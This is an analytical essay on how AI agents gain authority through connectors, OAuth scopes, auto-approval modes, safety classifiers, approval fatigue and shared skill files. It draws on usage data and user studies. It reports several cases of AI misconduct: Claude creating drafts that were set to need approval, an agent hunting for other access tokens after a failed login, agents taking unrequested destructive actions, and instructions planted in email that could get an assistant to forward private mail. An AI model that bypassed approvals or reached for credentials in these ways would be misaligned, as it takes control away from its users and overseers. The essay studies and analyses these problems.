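Many connectors follow a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* gives a sample request to search a list of issues for the word "crash". Apart from routine details, it consists of an address, an access token, the name of the tool and the search term. A request to delete an issue could look almost the same, with a different tool name. Whether it worked would depend on the permission rules and what the token covers.

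A common format also lets companies share the expense. OnePay, a personal finance app, supports Claude, ChatGPT and two other assistants through MCP, so it doesn't need a separate design for each. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (July 2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP software kits, four times the number at the start of the year.

### Scopes, switches and prompts

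OAuth is a standard that lets a program use someone's account through an access token, without learning the password. Each token carries one or more *scopes*, which are named permissions, such as permission to read mail. If a token covers only reading, Google will refuse to send a message with it, regardless of what the model writes or what rules the user has set in the assistant.

Adding a scope normally requires new consent from the user. Model Context Protocol (2025) adds support for incremental consent, where a connector starts with a few scopes and requests another when the agent needs it. The user doesn't have to grant everything at the start, but each later request is small and interrupts a task the user wants finished. The 2026 version brings MCP's authorization closer to ordinary OAuth practice (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

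ChatGPT's connection to Google makes it harder to grant access in small steps. OpenAI lets users choose which Google apps to link, but requires them to approve every permission it requests for those apps. Someone who only wants ChatGPT to search Gmail may therefore have to grant broader access at Google and rely on ChatGPT's settings to block the rest.

In an organisation, two administrators share the decision. OpenAI explains that the ChatGPT administrator chooses which actions to enable, ChatGPT requests the scopes they need, and the Google administrator decides whether to approve those scopes. If the ChatGPT administrator enables an action but the Google administrator blocks its scope, users get an error message. So both administrators must agree to an action that needs a new scope, and users may have to reconnect their accounts. The ChatGPT administrator alone can enable any action that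 fits within a scope already approved.

Eligible users can set up a ChatGPT task that runs whenever a new message reaches their Gmail account, under the Google approvals already in place. The assistant used to read mail when its user asked, but such a task lets a stranger start it by emailing the user.

Old approvals also tend to outlast the circumstances in which people gave them. Google connections stay in place when OpenAI introduces new permission scopes. Saved approvals also remained in effect when OpenAI redesigned the page where administrators control outside applications, according to its release notes.

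The last layer is ChatGPT's own permission setting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. The prompt to approve a single action can also change the level, because it may include a second button that allows low-risk actions from then on or always allows supported ones. A person who only meant to approve one calendar entry can therefore approve all later ones with one click. OpenAI limits this by withholding the "Always allow" button from members of managed workspaces and from actions that need an extra safety review, which may include sending email and making purchases.

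Administrators can make the decision for everyone at once. SiliconANGLE reports that companies can authorise sensitive actions in advance in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for office tasks. In Claude Code, a developer turns on auto mode with one typed command and a keyboard shortcut, and an administrator can disable it with one line in a settings file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Switching to auto mode also removes blanket permissions granted earlier, such as permission to run any command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

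### A mail assistant in four stages

Suppose a firm with fifty staff builds its own assistant around an existing model. The assistant first reads mail, then drafts replies, then sends them without asking, and finally makes purchases. The hours in this table are invented, and "both administrators" means the person who runs the mail system and the person who runs the assistant.

| Stage | What the firm must build | Who must agree | What it reuses | Hours to set up | Hours to test |
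|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Harness, Gmail connector, login, rules, activity log | Both administrators and every user | The model and the mailboxes | 80 | 20 |
| Draft replies | A drafting tool | Both administrators and every user | Harness, connector, rules, log | 8 | 20 |
| Send replies | A sending tool and a rule that allows it | The assistant's administrator | The same, plus the scope for drafts | 1 | 50 |
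| Make purchases | Payment method, links to suppliers, spending limits, a way to handle refunds | The finance director, the payment provider, the suppliers | Harness, rules, approval prompts, log | 60 | 60 |

Letting an email assistant write drafts takes little work, but it requires new consent because a token for reading doesn't allow the assistant to create them. Letting it send email requires no new consent, because Google's permission for drafts also covers sending. That step takes only a short tool description and a rule.

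If sending without approval would save the staff 50 hours in its first year, the firm wouldn't build an assistant from scratch just for that, because the harness, connector and login alone would take 80 hours. With drafting already in place, adding this permission takes only one hour. In the earlier notation, F is about 80, m is 1 and b is 50, so this is a cost-lowering slope in terms of set-up work.

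Purchases are different because most of what they need has nothing to do with mail, and a mailbox token can't be used to pay a supplier. Somebody has to arrange a payment method, decide how much the assistant may spend on what, and work out what happens when it orders the wrong thing. The firm doesn't have to build another harness and log, but 60 hours of work remain, and the people who must agree are mostly new to the project and have their own reasons to refuse.

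### A public office that stopped checking the post

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe a real system that went through similar stages at an unnamed public body. Documents arrive as PDFs, receipts and emails, and each one has to go to the right department with a summary. The organisation already had a document management system that its experts used for this work, and software that classified documents. The designers connected an agent to these systems and blocked it from changing anything outside the task. They had to add tools to turn documents into text and to send email. They also added two helper agents to write a summary of each document and a justification for where it should go.

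Safin and Balta grade what an agent can do on a five-level scale, and the email tool alone moved the agent from read-only access to actions that are easy to undo. They also note that the same model can have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another.

In one configuration, an expert had to check the classification, summary and justification before the agent could send anything. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers thought the expected number of misdirected documents was too low to justify checking every document, so they left that requirement out of the production system. An expert now sees only the documents the classifier is unsure about, and the agent sends the rest by itself.

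The reuse is clear, but it probably didn't take the organisation beyond its plans, since the designers were aiming for end-to-end automation from the start. They dropped the check because of how the classifier performed, rather than by default, and Volokh says a first step can supply this kind of experience. Safin and Balta don't give the error rate, the threshold or the hours of work, so readers can't tell how much less work the later steps took or whether the threshold was sensible.

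A sent email may also be harder to undo than they suggest. They reason that a person receives each document and can correct a mistake, but staff who receive another department's file may read it before forwarding it.

### What products let users grant and take back

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions: eight peer-reviewed publications, twelve preprints and one open-source project. In May and June 2026 they also tested five commercial agents. They linked the chatbots to a test Gmail account and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. They assigned the agents tasks under each available setting, withdrew the permission, and checked whether the withdrawal had taken effect.

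| Product | How users grant permission | How users change or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | By choosing another of the three options |
| Claude Cowork, for office work on a computer | By answering a prompt, for example about deleting files in a folder | New sessions start without the permission, but old ones keep it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | By approving each action, with no way to approve in advance | By disconnecting the account |
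| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | No permission settings |
| Codex, for programmers | By answering prompts, or by turning on an automated reviewer | By turning the reviewer off, for all tools at once |

Claude Cowork made permission much easier to grant than to withdraw. A user could give it access to a folder with one click, but Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke that access within the app. The permission was still active when a user reopened an old session. To remove it permanently, the user had to use operating system features, if any existed, or uninstall the app.

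Claude's settings had a different problem. When draft creation was set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created a draft without showing an approval prompt. A browser log showed the tool call marked as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. It bypassed the user's choice to be asked first, though one can defend it on the grounds that a person who asks for a draft presumably wants one and a draft does little harm. Users could rule out such automatic approval only by blocking the tool altogether.

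Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to offer two extremes. Either the user answers many prompts, or an automated reviewer decides with little explanation. People who tire of prompts tend to grant too much. The academic proposals are better at reducing prompts and at enforcing rules predictably (twelve of the 21 do each), but only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which the commercial agents mostly allow.

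The products are also changing quickly. In June the researchers found no way to give ChatGPT's chat mode permission in advance. According to a later OpenAI help page, many users can give advance permission for reading, low-risk actions, or in some cases everything. Users who had linked an account when ChatGPT was stricter could now loosen its permissions from a menu, without linking the account again.

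### Dots and the accounts they can reach

OpenAI launched dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations, on 29 September 2026 (*Introducing dots*). Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and works across whichever apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). With nothing connected, a dot can do research and write code, but it can't see its user's mail. To connect an account, the user picks the app, signs in to the provider, and reviews and approves the permissions (OpenAI describes these steps for ChatGPT apps generally).

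*Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that more than 4,000 apps are available. While its user is busy with other things, a dot, one of these agents, uses read-only tools to look through the connected apps for ways to help. An early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. This errand covers the mail assistant's first three stages, except that the dot asked before sending.

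The fourth stage followed on 2 December. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its Wallet feature available to American subscribers on the Plus plan, so that they can approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. For the firm in the example, adding purchases took 60 hours of work. This stage also required substantial new work, but OpenAI built the payment system once for everyone, so a subscriber deciding whether to use it doesn't have to do that work or pay for it directly.

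Signing in has become easier as well. ChatGPT's earlier agent mode paused at login pages so the user could take over the browser. Since 2 December, a dot can use a saved login once its user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that the user approves only the sign-in. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

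A login also gives much broader access than a scope, because a browser signed in to a shop can usually do most of what the customer can. Michael and Roesner encountered this in ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail in its remote browser without the permissions that chat mode required. OpenAI offers custom rules for dots and a separate check before they act, but those limits are OpenAI's own. The shop cannot tell that the customer only meant the dot to look at prices.

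Defaults changed too. During a preview that ended on 18 November, members of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace could use dots only if an administrator enabled them. From that date, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, dots became available unless the administrator opted out, so a workspace whose administrator did nothing gained access to them. This gave the dots very little reach, because each member still has to create one and connect accounts to it. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for apps in general, where an administrator makes an app available and, in most cases, each user must still log in.

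### What the setting doesn't pay for

Extending the connector, login, approval prompts and staff training from drafting to sending takes little extra work. But an organization also takes on burdens after it grants the authority to send, and those don't shrink in the same way.

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier let through 17% of them, or about nine, though the sample is small. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than having no checks but arguably worse than careful approval by hand.

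In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but took something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as if it authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history, which it didn't. In such cases, the agent's authority grows without anyone changing a setting, because the classifier applies an old approval to a new action.

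A first step can make the next one more dangerous as well as easier to set up. An assistant that only sends appointment reminders has no reason to read strangers' messages, but one that reads a mailbox takes in those messages along with its owner's private correspondence. While the assistant can't send anything out, an instruction planted in a stranger's message can do little harm. Once it can send, an attacker might get it to forward the private correspondence.

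Stored credentials carry a similar risk. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent that failed to log in began searching the computer for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different task.

Companies can reduce the exposure, mainly by taking authority away again. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* describes a setting that blocks an attacker's route for getting data out of ChatGPT. The setting also turns off live connectors and any action that changes something, so shopping agents stop working. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the setting but took it as a sign that ChatGPT can't fully block a determined attempt to steal data without it. OpenAI advises users of its agent mode to enable only the apps they need for a task and to avoid requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

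A new rule also doesn't settle who answers for a mistake. Safin and Balta warn that as agents act more independently, the chain between a decision and a responsible person gets longer and harder to trace. If an employee approves a message with the wrong figures in it, the firm knows whom to ask. If the assistant sends it under a rule that an administrator changed earlier, the client suffers the same harm, but responsibility is less clear because the administrator never saw the message.

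The firm still has to find out how well the assistant does its new job. OpenAI (2026) made this a selling point for Presence, its service for companies that deploy agents, arguing that the hard part is now making agents reliable rather than proving that they can work. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but a rough calculation supports the claim. Suppose the firm saves 50 hours a year by letting the assistant send 5,000 messages without approval, and each serious mistake takes 10 hours to fix. Five serious mistakes a year, or one in every 1,000 messages, would cancel the saving.

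To be 95% confident that the assistant does better than that, somebody would have to check about 3,000 messages and find no serious mistake. At a minute each, that would take 50 hours, which is the whole first year's saving. An administrator who counts only the labour of granting authority compares one hour with 50 and changes the rule. Once the firm counts the testing as well, sending saves no time overall in the first year, and if the firm skips the testing, it doesn't know whether sending is worthwhile at all. Broader authority is only a configuration change in terms of the labour of granting it, but the risk is as large as if the firm had built the assistant from scratch for that purpose.

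The firm could avoid much of the testing by counting serious mistakes in the drafts that its staff already read in the earlier stage. This would work only if somebody records the mistakes as well as correcting them. The count wouldn't measure the danger from prompt injection, because attackers choose their messages deliberately.

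## What usage data and experiments show about authority given to agents

A developer can switch off Claude Code's approval prompts in a few seconds, but new users mostly leave them on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, where the agent never asks for permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

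Anthropic describes the rise as gradual and interprets it as a sign of growing trust. It adds that Claude Code users all started on manual approval at the time, so some may have wanted a different setting from the start and only later switched to it.

The curve may also reflect differences between users rather than changes in their behavior. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day. If these heavy users preferred auto-approval from their first week, as they may have, the share would rise with experience even if nobody changed a setting. To rule that out, Anthropic would have to follow the same users across sessions.

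### Longer runs and more interruptions

Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from the user's message until Claude stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But a user who has turned off permission prompts can no longer stop Claude by refusing one and has to interrupt instead, so some of the extra interruptions may be objections that a newer user would have made at a prompt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

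Claude's longest turns, the stretches it works without stopping, also got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median hardly changed from about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

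Anthropic infers a *deployment overhang*, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this directly with its own figure, since METR measures how long a task would take a human and Anthropic measures how long Claude runs. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

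An overhang resembles F in the earlier notation, because the capable model already exists and lacks only permission. But the term suggests that users are too cautious, even though a 50% chance of success is a good reason to check on an agent before it has worked for five hours.

The study also covers nearly a million tool calls that other companies' software made through Anthropic's public interface. Privacy limits kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude judged the context of each call. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The data cover only Anthropic's models, and about half the calls concerned software engineering, where people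 can test the results fairly easily.

Skill matters as well as time spent with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which Claude rated how well each person understood the task. An instruction led to about five actions when it came from a novice and about twelve when it came from an expert. Much of that gap reflects the kind of work people were doing. After controlling for the work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% more actions per instruction, or roughly 40% in all. People who know exactly what they want apparently get more done per instruction without changing any setting.

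### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading prompts closely after answering many of them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the figure at 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex that approves about 99% of the requests it examines, a rate that fatigue can't explain. Stronger evidence of carelessness is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of requests for single actions. Even so, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach,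 not because they have spotted a danger.

Many users had changed their settings so that approval prompts seldom appeared. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written a rule that allowed shell commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% allowed something nearly as broad, such as any Python program. If those are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote such a rule wrote a very broad one. The share with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Approval prompts were switched off from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

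Trębacz and colleagues, who built the reviewer at OpenAI, found similar habits among their coworkers. A sizeable minority of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside its *sandbox*, a closed-off area of the computer that limits what an agent can reach. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of Codex with the checks off.

Independent surveys suggest that these habits also exist outside the two companies' records. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. A third of those 107 said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. Respondents were describing their own diligence,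 so actual practice is probably less careful. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because the person may just be tired.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who reviewed code carefully didn't reliably review actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers accounted for how much and how long each developer had used agents.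 Both surveys relied on volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Fatigue makes authority harder to withhold, because every prompt interrupts the work. Granting it still takes a few seconds. In the earlier notation, a stream of prompts raises b, the value of switching them off, and leaves m unchanged. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and finds that 80 involved users who had allowed every action in advance. They accepted the risk because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. We can't calculate a rate of harm from the 80 reports, because we don't know how many people did the same and lost nothing.

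### The change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. People who had never chosen a mode saw a notice and were moved to auto mode. Those who had chosen another default might get a single message asking whether they wanted to switch. Defaults set by a team's administrator did not change.

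From 7 August, Anthropic also stopped charging users on those plans for the small amount of extra computing the classifier uses for each tool call. Enterprise customers and companies using Claude through cloud services still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. By then the policy had spread from a programmers' tool to products people use for ordinary office work. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes auto mode as the default for terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code on every plan. Some actions still trigger a prompt in every mode, including any that the user or organisation has specifically marked for approval.

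The new default, auto mode, gives the agent more authority than it had when users answered permission prompts, but less than it had when they switched all checks off. Anthropic had both groups of users in mind, and its argument for the change depends on how many had switched all checks off.

### The case that automated checks are safer

Anthropic's argument starts from how people behave in practice. In March it acknowledged that a careful person who reads every command might well do better than the classifier, but few people work like that for long. Users accept 97% of requests, write rules that let nearly everything through, or turn prompts off altogether. If prompts lead users to run a quarter of sessions with no checks, a reasonably good check that doesn't annoy them could prevent more harm than a stricter one they avoid.

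To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. At one point in each session, the text of an approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful.

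Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, raising the rate by about half a percentage point over the classifier alone. The remaining 110 commands would have been allowed by both.

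Testers also did worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is much better evidence of fatigue than the 97% acceptance rate, because every command in the comparison was dangerous. Fatigue doesn't explain most of the failures, however, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

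The setting probably lowered the testers' score. They had none of their own files at risk and were paid to finish a task, and developers might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work. Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands, which may have been ones its classifier handles well. But the classifier missed 11% of them, not far from the 17% it missed in Anthropic's earlier test on real cases, so the experiment doesn't seem to have made it look much better than it is.

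People appeared more discerning in a smaller independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans who don't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

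Yan's participants had an easier job. Their prompts described each action in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers had to understand a command. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had reason to stay alert, and the session lasted only about eleven minutes. The two experiments suggest that approval prompts can work when they are few and readable and the answer is often no, but coding agents usually meet none of these conditions.

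Yan also tested a milder form of automated review than Anthropic's. A model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the task. Participants blocked those seven only 53.9% of the time.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to data analysis. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a live database, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. There was a gap at every severity level Anthropic tested.

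Auto mode sessions can run longer, so they may offer more chances for something to go wrong, which makes the lower rate more impressive. But people chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for risky changes to live systems. If users followed that advice, manual sessions would include more risky work and would look more dangerous even if manual approval made each one safer.

The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. At hypothetical rates of one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto-mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in about six of every 10,000 manual sessions and seven of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions. Auto mode would then have no advantage.

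In a third-party evaluation of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Much of this resistance comes from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with the checks off. The classifier has also stopped serious mistakes inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to end processes across about two thousand computing units and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

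This is good evidence that auto mode is safer than careless approval, and very good evidence that it is safer than no approval at all. It doesn't show that auto mode is safer than prompts redesigned to be rarer and clearer, which Anthropic didn't test. All the data come from Anthropic, which made the decision and gains when people use its agents more. Safety is also a separate question from authority. Even if Anthropic is right that the new default prevents harm, agents now do much more without asking.

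### Telling lower cost from trust or habit

If people gradually give agents more authority while the setting stays equally easy to use, reduced effort can't be the reason. They have either come to trust the agent or grown tired of the prompts. If authority jumps when a new mode or default arrives, reduced effort is the better explanation, because trust doesn't change overnight. Most of the figures so far fit the gradual pattern.

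| Figure | Change in what it took to grant authority | Pattern | What it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval, from 20% to over 40% of sessions | None reported | Gradual | Trust or habit, unless heavy users differ from the start |
| Interruptions, from 5% to 9% of turns | None reported | Gradual | A different way of supervising |
| Longest turns, from under 25 to over 45 minutes | None reported | Gradual | Trust, harder tasks or a better product |
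| Broad command rules, up about a point a week | None reported | Gradual | Fatigue |
| Dangerous commands stopped, from 17% to 5% | None | Gradual, within a session | Fatigue |
| 97% of prompts accepted; 25% of sessions started without prompts | Not applicable | Snapshots | Neither |
| Use of Codex's automated reviewer inside OpenAI | New mode | Apparently fast | Cost |
| Claude Code after 14 August | New default, lower price | No published before-and-after figures | Should test cost, but can't yet |

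The OpenAI case looks most like a jump. Trębacz and colleagues calculate that with the automated reviewer on, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. In their illustration, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have needed someone's approval. The reviewer allows 713 of those and refuses seven, and Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so the user hears about only three. Within about a week of the public release, this mode accounted for most of the text processed by the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI. But staff may have had the reviewer for some time before the release, and a few people running agents all day could account for much of the text.

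*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The article appeared on 7 August, a week before the default changed, so the figure must describe people or employers who had already chosen auto mode, and who may have done so because they had long jobs to run. It therefore does not show that auto mode caused a jump. The same caveat applies to Anthropic's finding that teams and enterprises using auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes.

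Anthropic could probably settle the question for Claude Code with records it already has. It removed the charge for the classifier on 7 August and changed the default for some plans on 14 August. Daily figures on which mode people used would show whether use rose when the price fell, when the default changed, or steadily throughout. Enterprise customers, who still had to opt in, would provide a comparison, much as states without withholding did for Dušek. The effect of the default should be easy to see, but the effect of the price probably won't be clear, because the changes were only a week apart and the announcement alone will have led some people to switch.

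The number of people who switched back would be just as useful. If nearly everyone who moved to auto mode stayed there, they may have liked it or never looked at the setting. A later message asking them to choose again, with both options equally prominent, would help distinguish these explanations.

This test can mislead even with good data. An easier new option can spread slowly while people hear about it, so a gradual rise doesn't rule out ease as the cause. People may also read a default as the maker's advice, so a jump would partly reflect trust in the company.

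### When authority is nearly free

A third group in Yan's experiment provides more direct evidence of whether people grant more authority when doing so is easy. They had to set a standing rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Because they had to pick something, "allow" took no more effort than "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "allow" for only ten, so ease was evidently not enough to make them give authority away. However, they faced only 18 actions, so turning off the prompts would have saved them little.

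Yet this group approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, more than either of the other groups. They blocked about 40% of the seven excessive actions, compared with 59.6% among people who approved everything one at a time. Some of the group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomized one. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had things under control.

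OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) treats the company's employees as an example of what happens when people have easy access to capable agents. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), Codex produced 99.8% of the AI output OpenAI's employees used, compared with 63% at outside organisations and 16.5% among individuals. These figures measure how much people use agents, not how much they let agents do without approval, and OpenAI's staff are not typical users.

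The timing of adoption inside the company is more informative. Codex was available to staff throughout, but the average employee used it for less than 10% of their AI work until August 2025. Engineers had moved most of their work to it by December, and the legal, finance and recruiting departments followed around April 2026. Adoption therefore took most of a year even with easy access, and the product improved a great deal in that time.

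Wu and colleagues found that the amount of autonomy developers gave an agent depended much more on the developer than on the task. Differences between people explained about 28% of the variation in their ratings, differences between activities explained only about 2%, and the rest was unexplained. Many of these developers used the same few products and had much the same settings available, so they should have differed less if ease of use mattered most.

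Developers also respond to how much damage an agent might do. Asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of those who replied to Wu and colleagues wanted agents that they could confine, observe or reverse. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more likely to grant permission if the agent was working in an isolated environment. A safeguard can therefore be the first step of a cost-lowering slope, because people let agents do more once a company has built a sandbox to contain them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. Whether this slope is worrying depends on how well the sandbox contains the agents.

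### Authority that arrives with an update or a copied file

In late 2025, Cursor, another company that makes a coding agent, began running commands automatically in a sandbox without network access. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company made the change because users had been writing overly broad rules. One user then complained, in a forum post titled *Dangerous change in last update!*, that the agent had saved a set of code changes with a command that wasn't on the user's list of allowed ones. The user couldn't find a setting between approving every command and accepting the new behaviour. This is a single report, but it describes an agent gaining authority without its user deciding to grant it.

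Copied instructions can have a similar effect on a larger scale. A *skill* is a file of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs it, and people share skills freely. Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public code collections in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*. About one in seventeen contained an instruction that reduced human oversight, for example by telling the agent to proceed without confirmation. Of these instructions, 70.1% applied in all circumstances.

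Few people wrote such instructions themselves. Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families and found that 2.4% of the families containing these instructions accounted for half of all the copies. People who adopted a skill rarely changed what it said about oversight. Someone who copies a skill for publishing software may want only the publishing steps but also gets the line about not asking. Of the evidence in this area, this comes closest to showing authority spreading because granting it takes no effort and nobody considers it.

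Instructions that increased oversight were more common in skills than instructions that reduced it, and they presumably spread by copying as well. A skill can't remove a prompt that the software enforces, though it may steer the agent towards a command that skips one. Sanko and Tian studied only the skill files, so they don't know how often agents followed the instructions or what happened next.

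### Organisations that kept a limit

Not every organisation has loosened its agents' permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which scientists use agents to run large computing jobs. By default, the agent may read anything it needs and edit files in the user's own project, but it must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory and before submitting each job, however well earlier jobs went. The designers added the home directory rule after trying the system out, because an agent that could edit its own settings might change what it was allowed to do.

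Even at companies that Anthropic presents as enthusiasts for auto mode, some users have kept limits they could easily have removed. Vorwerck describes Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. The engineering manager there configured it not to approve Slack messages or emails because he disliked having Claude act for him when he was dealing with another person. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, goes back to checking every action manually when working on live systems.

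In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more willing to grant an agent access if it was read-only. But 58.9% said they would never give an agent any access to their email or other personal information.

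## Rules and designs meant to keep the next step expensive

The manager at Garner Health who stopped Claude from approving emails could reverse that decision in a few seconds, and so could his successor. The slippery slope inefficiency is the rejection of a good first step for fear of the next. Volokh's two remedies for it are meant to be harder for other people to undo than the manager's decision. One is a legal right that forbids the further step, B, and the other is equipment that can't be used for B.

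### A right that forbids the further step

Volokh argues that a right to own guns can help some gun control laws pass. Voters who would accept gun registration but fear it would lead to confiscation can support registration once they expect the courts to strike confiscation down.

The right doesn't have to be very reliable to have this effect. The moderate in the earlier camera example voted no because a 30-point rise in the chance of face recognition meant 6 million in expected harm, against a benefit of 3 million. Now suppose the moderate thinks a court would have a 60% chance of blocking face recognition. The increase falls to 12 points and the added harm to 2.4 million, so the cameras are worth supporting. The moderate would break even if the court's chance of blocking it were 50%.

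A later court can overrule the decision that recognised a right, and voters can amend a constitution, but both are harder than passing an ordinary law. Volokh also sees a risk in the other direction, because once courts recognise a right to own guns, judges and voters may come to value it more and extend it until it rules out the gun register too.

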